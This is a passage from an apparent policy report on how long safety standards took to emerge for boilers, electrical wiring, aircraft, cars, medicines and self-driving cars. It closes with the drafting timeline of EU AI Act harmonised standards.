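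Better measurements would have to come from the AI companies. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed that they report how much of their code AI writes and reviews and how much more productive it makes their staff, but 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* notes that the companies may not want to share such data. Researchers can survey thousands of nurses and office workers about their use of AI, but for the workplaces where the two sides disagree most, they rely largely on figures the companies choose to publish.

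## When did boilers, electrical wiring and aircraft get safety standards?

The DeepMind group's second premise is that safety standards take many years to develop. The history of boilers, electrical wiring and aircraft only partly supports this. In the United States, electrical wiring had a national safety code 15 years after Edison's first central station opened, and aircraft had federal safety rules 12 years after the first scheduled airline flight. Steamboat boilers took 45 years to get an effective standard, and factory boilers took about a century.

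| Technology (United States) | First commercial use | Wide use | First widely accepted standard | First binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1830s | 1852 | 1826 in Alabama, 1838 nationally |
| Factory boilers | Early 1800s | About 1870 | 1915 | 1907 in Massachusetts |
| Electrical wiring | 1882 | 1920s | 1897 | Varied by city and state |
| Aircraft | 1914 | 1950s | 1926–27 | 1926 |

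### Steamboats

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which fire turns water to steam, and if the metal gives way, the steam explodes outward. On early steamboats, the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where crews kept the fire going to save time. With the pump stopped, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

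Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes these laws as virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Historians consider this the first federal research grant.

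The work took from 1831 to 1836, and the team even blew up boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the results. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that pumping water into very hot steam lowered the pressure. But the institute published the report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in an 1849 report, of which 10,000 copies were printed.

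Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. It required inspectors to check each boiler twice a year but didn't specify what to check. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, his only income from the job. Many inspections were cursory or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn very little just by looking at a boiler.

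The act of 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler meant for 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits but doesn't explode. The act also capped working pressure at 110 pounds, required a locked safety valve that the crew couldn't tamper with, and created a federal inspection service that licensed engineers and pilots.

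Langlois and his co-authors estimated traffic, explosions and deaths on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi and its tributaries, for every year from 1825 to 1860. Their figures add up as follows:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | 95 | 994 | 26 | 277 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
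| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The death rate fell by two-thirds between the first two periods, even though the 1838 law was weak. The number of deaths rose only because traffic grew so much. Boats were getting safer all along, so Langlois and colleagues disagree with the historian John G. Burke's 1966 account of an unregulated industry that failed until the government stepped in. Builders replaced cast iron with wrought iron in boiler heads, and from about 1850 many boats had separate pumps that kept working at the dock.

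To separate the effect of the 1852 act from this trend, they fitted the equation

$$\ln E_t = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma \ln A_t + \delta \ln L_t + \rho R_t$$

Here $E_t$ is the number of explosions per million person-miles in year $t$, $A_t$ is the average age of the boats and $L_t$ is a measure of how crowded they were. $R_t$ equals 1 from 1853 onward and 0 before, so $\rho$ measures any sudden change after the act. The estimate of $\rho$ was -1.049. Since $e^{-1.049}$ is about 0.35, explosions were about 65% less frequent than the trend predicted. The same method showed no effect for the 1838 act.

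The better pumps arrived only shortly before the 1852 act, so some of that 65% may be due to them. The comparison is still useful because both laws required inspections, but only the second specified how to measure whether a boiler was strong enough.

### Factory boilers

The federal law did not cover boilers on land. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection of land boilers too, but insurance companies were the main inspectors for decades.

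After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester, England, formed an association to inspect boilers, and in 1859 another company began to combine inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combined service to the United States in 1866. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916, explains how the business worked. A factory with two boilers might insure them and its buildings for $4,000 and pay $40 a year. About half of all premiums went to inspection, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged about 22,000 of them dangerous.

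Yet boilers kept exploding. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) gives Hartford's count for 1880 as 170 explosions and 259 deaths. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California safety engineer, reports 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year by the early 1900s. Explosions increased partly because there were more boilers, about 100,000 by 1890, and partly because engineers ran them at higher pressures. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, puts typical pressures at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890.

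Insurance was voluntary, so owners of the worst-kept boilers could easily go without it. Inspectors could also miss defects. On March 10, 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A Hartford manager, quoted in J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". The usual explanation is a crack in a lap seam, where the overlapping edges of two plates hide the metal between them. If inspectors couldn't find such cracks, preventing them required a rule about how to build boilers.

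Massachusetts set up a board to write rules, passed a boiler law in 1907 over manufacturers' objections, and published detailed rules in 1908. Other states then wrote their own, and a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* (Brennan, 2019) quotes an official who had seen a single boiler with 22 stamps, one for each standard it met.

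This patchwork gave manufacturers a reason to want a common code. The president of ASME, who also ran a boiler company, proposed one in 1911, and ASME published it in 1915 as a book of 114 pages. It limited the pressure in a cylindrical boiler by a formula:

$$P = \frac{T\,t\,E}{R\,F}$$

$T$ is the strength of the steel, $t$ its thickness, $R$ the boiler's radius and $E$ the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. $F$ is a safety factor. A boiler with steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, plates half an inch thick, a radius of 36 inches and a seam 80% as strong as the plate should burst at about 611 pounds per square inch. New boilers had a safety factor of 5, so this one could run at up to 122. When California adopted the code in 1917, it set a factor of 5.5 for existing lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old, which would reduce the limit to 111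 if this boiler were one of them.

Some engineers and railway managers fought the code. One Philadelphia boilermaker accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. In California, western manufacturers feared eastern firms would take over the market. But Cook reports that the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply, though wartime demand probably helped.

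ASME calls the safety record after the code outstanding but gives no death figures to compare with earlier ones. A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because factories were replacing their own steam engines with electric motors in the same years.

### Electrical wiring

In May 1881 Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". That same year one insurer reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* says the New York insurers issued five simple rules in 1881, before Edison had opened his Pearl Street station. One rule required wires that could safely carry 50% more current than the equipment connected to them.

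Insurers could move quickly because they already had a system for preventing fires. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, fitted a mill with fire pumps and heavy, slow-burning beams, but the insurer refused to lower the premium. *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* describes how Allen responded by founding a mutual insurance company, in which mill owners insured one another and so had a direct interest in how carefully the others managed their mills. By the time electric light arrived, such companies had decades of experience with inspection and only had to add wiring to what they inspected. They later set up laboratories to test fire equipment.

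In 1893 the insurers published national rules for installing wires, switches and other electrical products. Another group of insurers sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to check the wiring at that year's World's Fair in Chicago. In 1894 Merrill used insurers' money to open a laboratory there to test electrical products. The laboratory later became Underwriters Laboratories.

By 1895 the country had five competing electrical codes. In March 1896, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, 23 people met in New York to agree on one. Merrill represented the insurers, and Francis Crocker, the professor who had visited the Taftville mill, represented the electrical engineers. Telegraph companies, architects and street railways also sent delegates. The group published the National Electrical Code in 1897, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters issued it as its own requirements.

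The code was not a law, but insurers gave it force. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised factory owners to require, in every contract for electrical work, that the electrician follow the code and use approved fittings. An owner who ignored the rules risked losing insurance cover. Cities and states later wrote the code into law at different dates.

Insurers also had a simple problem to solve. An overloaded wire gets hot in a theatre for the same reason as in a cotton mill, so one rule could cover both.

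But the insurers wrote rules mainly for fire, the harm they paid for, and electricity also killed people by shock. The Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, later agreed with the fire-protection association to write a separate safety code, and work on it began only in the 1910s.

### Aircraft

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. The first scheduled airline opened in Florida on January 1, 1914. It carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay and closed within months. After the First World War, pilots bought cheap surplus army planes and toured the country selling rides and performing stunts. The Post Office began flying mail in 1918, and more than thirty of its pilots died over the next nine years. No federal law required a pilot to have a licence or an aircraft to pass an inspection.

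Aircraft manufacturers and would-be airlines asked Congress for federal safety rules. Most people thought flying was dangerous, and a stunt pilot's crash in a worn-out plane frightened every company's customers. A careful company couldn't easily prove that it was different. Banks and insurers were wary of the business, and companies that planned to fly across the country did not want different rules in each state. Federal rules would reassure the public, and the government would also pay for lights and radio beacons along the routes.

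The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and investigating accidents. The department's regulations took effect at the end of the year, and in March 1927 it issued the first type certificate, which approved an aircraft's design. To get a certificate, a manufacturer submitted drawings and calculations of the loads each part could bear. Government engineers checked them, and an inspector tested the aircraft in flight. The manufacturer could then build and sell matching aircraft without having each one tested from scratch.

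The department could write such rules within months because engineers already knew how to test an airframe. They could put a model in a wind tunnel, or turn a wing upside down and pile sandbags on it until it broke. Europe had also started earlier, with an international convention signed in Paris in 1919 that required airworthiness certificates for flights between member countries. The United States never ratified it.

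Accident investigations helped find problems that these tests missed. In March 1931 an airliner lost a wooden wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people on board, including the football coach Knute Rockne. Inspectors could not check the glued joints inside such a wing without opening it up. The department temporarily grounded aircraft of that type, and airlines soon turned to metal aircraft.

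Investigators had been reluctant to publish the causes of particular crashes, partly because lawyers could use their findings in court. In 1934 Congress gave them the power to compel witnesses to testify and barred the use of their reports in lawsuits for damages. So even though the aviation industry wanted rules, it took eight more years for crash investigation, one of its most important safety methods, to work properly.

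### What set the pace?

Disasters often determined when legislators acted. The explosion of the steamboat *Moselle* led to the 1838 act, and the Brockton explosion led to the Massachusetts rules. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before that act, but Langlois and colleagues count fewer than 400 deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined.

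But disasters didn't always lead to safety standards. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,500 people, but the United States was recovering from the Civil War and hardly investigated. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) describes how explosions of land boilers in Britain led to inquiries and frequent demands for action, but never to regular state inspection. The American electrical code, by contrast, followed many ordinary fires.

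Who paid for the losses seems to explain more of the difference in speed. When wiring burned down a mill, an insurer lost money at once and could require safer wiring from the next owner. When a steamboat exploded, most of the loss fell on the dead passengers' families. The 1838 act made an explosion itself evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many boat owners had too little money to pay damages. Even Hartford's early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings, but not injured workers. By the time ASME wrote its code, states were requiring employers to compensate injured workers, and California issued its boiler rules under a workers' compensation law.

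Measurement was necessary for a good standard but not sufficient. The Franklin Institute finished its boiler experiments 16 years before Congress required a pressure test, and rules for land boilers came another half-century later. Writing the first wiring rules took very little science.

Industry support depended on what the rules would cost and what they would replace. Western steamboat owners backed the 1852 act partly because the government would take over the cost of inspections. Boilermakers objected to the first state's rules, but some of them helped write a national code once they had to satisfy many states. Airlines wanted rules from the start because they had few customers and could gain many more.

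These causes are hard to separate with so few cases. Wiring and aircraft also came later than boilers, when engineers and insurers had more experience writing standards. The 1896 conference on wiring even met in ASME's hall. Still, the insurers' role suggests that a new technology may get standards soonest for harms that somebody already pays for, and much later for other harms.

### First versions and unfinished ones

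Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, says that effective safety standards for new technologies have often taken many decades to establish and mature. The histories in this section are better evidence that standards take decades to mature than that they take decades to establish. Electricity and aviation both had a usable standard well before they had finished spreading. When the first National Electrical Code came out, electric motors drove very little of the machinery in American factories, and in 1920 only about a third of homes had electricity. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 400,000 in 1930.

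Both codes needed repeated revision. The 1920 edition of the electrical code was already the thirteenth, according to NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019). ASME's boiler code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 by 2001, as engineers added rules for materials, welding methods and nuclear power plants. This is close to what the DeepMind group meant by standards evolving along with uses, but people benefited from the first versions while the revisions continued.

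People remember these standards because they worked and are still in use. Few remember the state steamboat laws of the 1820s and 1830s, or the steamboat safety guard that the Treasury promoted in the 1850s. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, presents the guard as a failure of scientific technology. The table omits technologies that never got a good standard, so the typical wait for one is probably longer than these cases suggest.

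## How were safety tests made to predict real harm?

Safety tests for cars and medicines came to predict real harm because people compared the results with injuries and deaths, then changed the tests that had missed harms. This calibration depends on use, because nobody can count the deaths a product causes until people are using it. Americans drove cars for about seventy years before the federal government set safety standards. Medicine regulators came to require trials with volunteers before a drug could be sold. It can take a lot of use to find out whether a machine is safe, as self-driving cars show.

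Crash-test ratings are hard to check against real deaths because different cars can attract different kinds of drivers. If drivers of a two-star car die twice as often as drivers of a five-star car, the test may be good, or the two-star car may appeal to young men who drive fast. Researchers therefore have to find crashes that are alike in everything except the rating.

### Cars

In the early 1950s, when most American safety campaigns told drivers to be careful, researchers at Cornell University began collecting police and medical reports to learn what injured people inside cars. They found that people thrown out of a car were several times more likely to die than people who stayed in it. Manufacturers responded with stronger door latches.

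Engineers also needed to know how much force a body could take. In 1954 John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode a rocket sled at 632 miles an hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds. At Wayne State University in Detroit, Lawrence Patrick and his colleagues dropped the heads of cadavers onto steel plates. They found that a skull can survive a very hard blow if it is short, but only a much weaker one if it lasts longer. Regulators later used a formula based on this work, the Head Injury Criterion:

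$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the acceleration of a dummy's head in multiples of gravity (g), and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times, in seconds, when the worst stretch of the crash starts and ends. The original legal limit was 1,000. A head that slows steadily at 80 g for 0.015 seconds scores $0.015 \times 80^{2.5}$, or about 859. If an airbag spreads the same change of speed over twice the time, the head slows at 40 g for 0.03 seconds and the score falls to about 304.

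The formula leaves out twisting of the head, which can also injure the brain. It was still good enough for engineers to replace cadavers with dummies. In 1976, General Motors introduced the Hybrid III, a dummy that laboratories still use.

Congress passed a car safety act in 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in 1967 and 1968. They required seat belts, padded interiors and steering columns that collapse in a crash. In 1979 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles an hour and publishing the results so that buyers could compare models.

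Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, checked in 1994 whether those results predicted deaths. He studied head-on collisions between two cars, because both drivers are in the same crash, and adjusted for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex. Belted drivers of cars with good scores were 20% to 25% less likely to die than those in cars with poor scores. The agency had been publishing results for fifteen years before it had such clear evidence that the test worked.

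A later test predicted real harm better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, began rating cars for side crashes in 2003. In 2011 Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund compared its ratings with deaths in real crashes. They included only cars with side airbags as standard, so that they weren't just measuring the benefit of airbags. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". The reduction was 64% for "acceptable" cars and 49% for "marginal" ones. The risk of death fell with each higher rating, as one would hope from a calibrated test.

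Crash records also show what a test misses. In 2009 IIHS researchers studied frontal crashes that had seriously injured or killed people in cars with good ratings. In nearly a quarter of these crashes, the car had hit something with only the outer edge of its front, outside the main beams that absorb energy. In existing tests, the impact covered the whole front or 40% of it. In 2012 the institute added a "small overlap" test, in which it covers a quarter. Of the first eleven cars tested, all midsize luxury models, only three were rated acceptable or better.

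Manufacturers soon improved their scores, but some strengthened only the driver's side, the side the institute tested. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. It began rating the passenger side the next year. A test can lose some of its predictive value when manufacturers design for it, so testers have to keep checking its results against injuries.

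Some gaps between crash tests and real injuries lasted much longer. The dummy usually used in frontal crash tests represents an average-sized man. In 2011 Dipan Bose and his colleagues found that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of serious injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes.

### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a sweet liquid. The drug was dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but the law did not require it to test whether the liquid was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

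In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A simple animal experiment would have been enough to stop Massengill's product, but regulators had to wait for better testing methods to assess drugs with subtler effects.

That science came largely from a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, which Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948. The drug was too scarce to give to everyone. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to assign 107 patients to either streptomycin with bed rest or bed rest alone. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were likely to be similar in other respects. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone.

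After five years, 32 patients in the first group and 35 in the second had died. In many patients the bacteria had become resistant to the drug. The six-month result was correct, but it predicted long-term survival poorly. Doctors learned to combine streptomycin with a second drug, which made resistance less likely.

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. The drug seemed unusually safe because even huge doses didn't kill rodents, but it harmed unborn children, and more than 10,000 babies were born with deformities before companies withdrew it. Researchers later found that rabbits were much more sensitive to this effect than rats, so testers needed to choose the right species as well as test for the right kind of harm.

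The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American company for more evidence. She was worried mainly about nerve damage, not birth defects. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law, requiring companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. When the FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market since 1938, it found that more than 1,000 were not effective.

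Even a controlled trial can measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s many doctors gave encainide or flecainide to heart attack survivors because these drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, and patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then measured deaths. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Doctors had been using the suppression of irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for survival, but the drugs that suppressed them also caused deaths.

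Drug trials before approval usually include at most a few thousand people, so they can easily miss rare or delayed harm. Britain set up its Yellow Card system in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected reactions to drugs already on sale. These reports are less useful when a drug causes a common illness, because many patients would have had it anyway. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

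Medicine shows that a society can require products to be tested before they are sold. Checking that the tests predict harm still requires people to take the drug, but they are volunteers, in limited numbers, and doctors watch them for harm. The delay also keeps the drug from patients it would have helped. The system relies on the pill on sale being the same as the one that was approved. Self-driving cars are harder to test this way because their software keeps changing.

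### How many miles would be enough?

The most obvious way to test a self-driving car is to drive it and count the crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far one would have to go (Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*). Suppose the chance of a death in any mile is $F$. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $F$, a company has to drive far enough without a death that such luck would happen only 5% of the time at that rate:

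$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $F$, a test needs about $n = 3/F$ trials without a failure, because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$ when $F$ is small. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $F$ is 0.0000000109 per mile and $n$ is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same formula, a drug trial would have to treat about 30,000 people and see no cases to rule out a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000.

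A total of 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. Even a car with a fifth of human drivers' death rate would have about a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

It takes far more driving to show a modest improvement. If $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate and $\lambda_1$ is the car's true rate, the distance needed is

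$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. That distance would limit the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected with less driving. Kalra and Paddock found that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove cars safe before they went on sale, and that companies would also need simulations, staged scenarios and pilot programmes. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely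 because of better car design.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers:

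| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Although three serious crashes is a small number, luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if the true average for that distance were nine, Waymo would have had only about a 2% chance of three or fewer.

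An outside study supports the result. Researchers at IIHS, an insurers' institute, read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

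The researchers judged the crashes independently but relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Companies have to report crashes but not the distance they drive, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. They also had to sort the reports by hand, and the full paper, *Rise of the machines*, warns that this won't remain practical as fleets grow.

Waymo's total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that doesn't show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles. Their figure is also based on the national death rate, which is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical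 conclusion about deaths.

The figures also don't cover freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them and excludes them from its human benchmarks. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Another tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, state regulators called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, but its corrections had not fixed the problem.

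Waymo said nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and no car hit anything, so they would not have appeared in its crash figures. The regulators were right not to rely on those figures alone, because a very good record on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars will perform on a freeway with a lane closed. This is a problem of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test setting.

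### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles also combine many versions of its software and several types of vehicle. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as warning that the current technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that dividing them by version would leave too few miles for each. It says it tests every new version separately before release.

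Whether a fleet can gather enough evidence before its software changes depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every two months. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. If a software version had no serious crashes, it would take about 14 million miles, or less than four weeks, to establish with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than theirs. Establishing the same for deaths, using the national rate, would take 69 weeks without a death, and the company would have replaced the software about eight times by then.

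Discarding all the miles driven before a software update would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant argues that engineers can be certain all the earlier evidence is still relevant only if nothing has changed. The participant and several colleagues had studied how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from designing and testing a car.

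An invented example shows how that works. Engineers are 80% sure that a new version has a fifth of the human death rate, and think there is a 20% chance that it is no better than a human. They then drive 100 million miles without a death. The chance of this is about 80% if the car is safer and 34% if it isn't, so their confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.80}{0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.34} \approx 0.90$$

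This takes much less driving than starting from nothing, but the answer depends heavily on the first 80%. An update that looks minor to its designers could change how a car behaves in a rare situation, and they might not know that their old evidence no longer applies.

### Standards without a pass mark

American car standards were little help with this. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that a self-driving car could meet every federal safety standard and still drive into a wall, because the standards covered the vehicle but not how it drove.

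In April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for vehicles without a human driver. A company that follows it has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicle is acceptably safe. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that UL 4600 is not a test and quotes Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying "We're not standardizing the product". A third edition in 2023 added material on self-driving trucks (UL, 2023).

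A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems in June 2026. The regulations took a decade of preparation and two years of intensive drafting, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, and keep monitoring its cars after release. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

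That last requirement is hard to turn into a test. The rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs. This is a reasonable way to regulate a machine that changes every few months. It is also close to what Kalra and Paddock recommended in 2016, which was rules that regulators would review and revise as evidence came in. But the approach leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not proof that the technology is safe.

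Before the vote, a UN official argued that it was normal in motoring to settle the rules before rolling out a technology (Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*). Waymo had by then been carrying passengers for more than five years, though the rules may still come first in countries where driverless cars have yet to arrive.

### Six histories compared

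The table counts years from first commercial use. It lists steamboat and factory boilers separately because their rules came so many years apart.

| Technology | First commercial use | Accepted standard | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1852 (45 years) | 1838 (31 years) |
| Factory boilers | Early 1800s | 1915 (about a century) | 1907, Massachusetts (about a century) |
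| Electrical wiring | 1882 | 1897 (15 years) | Varied by city and state |
| Aircraft | 1914 | 1926–27 (12–13 years) | 1926 (12 years) |
| Cars | 1896 | 1967–68 (71–72 years) | 1966 (70 years) |
| Modern medicines | 1899 | 1962 (63 years) | 1938 (39 years) |
| Self-driving cars | 2020 | 2020, UL 4600 (0 years) | 2026, UN rules (6 years, where countries apply them) |

Other dates would be just as defensible in several rows. The count for medicines starts with aspirin and ends with the requirement for controlled studies, but people had sold remedies for centuries, and the United States had a book of purity standards in 1820 and a federal drug-labelling law in 1906. Counting aircraft from the Wright brothers' first flight adds 11 years. Counting self-driving cars from the start of Google's project gives 11 years until UL 4600. But California began requiring companies to report test crashes in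 2014, six years before Waymo's public service.

The column for standards also mixes different kinds of standards. The wiring code gave electricians rules they could follow immediately, whereas UL 4600 describes how a company should argue that its car is safe. The count for cars would be 98 years if it ended with Kahane's evidence that a crash test predicted deaths.

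## How long does it take to make an AI safety standard now?

The European Union's first AI standard with legal weight took almost 41 months, from the European Commission's request in May 2023 to official recognition in October 2026. It covers how a company manages its work and includes no test of whether an AI system is safe. The request listed nine other subjects, none of which had a recognised standard by late October. Some other AI guidance has taken only nine months, but it has less legal force and leaves more decisions to companies.

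### What the standards are for

The EU's AI Act puts many of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or police use in investigations. Many of these duties are general. Under Article 9, for instance, a provider has to reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify who should judge this or how. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that lawmakers left such details to technical experts, who would write them into harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover.

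### From request to recognition

The Commission starts by sending a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies. Experts from the member countries then write a draft. CEN and CENELEC don't pay them, and the draft moves on only when they reach consensus. Each country then collects comments on the draft and votes on it, a stage called the enquiry. If countries want opposite changes, the experts can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" in the final vote, or drop the disputed passage, in which case the standard may not cover everything the Commission asked for. After the final vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. It gains legal weight only after the Commission has checked it against the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

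CEN aims to open the enquiry 11.5 months after a project is registered, close it three months later and open the final vote at 23.5 months. Harmonised standards usually take longer. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* gives an average drafting time of 3.1 years in 2024, including the votes, or 4.4 years when the experts started from an international standard.

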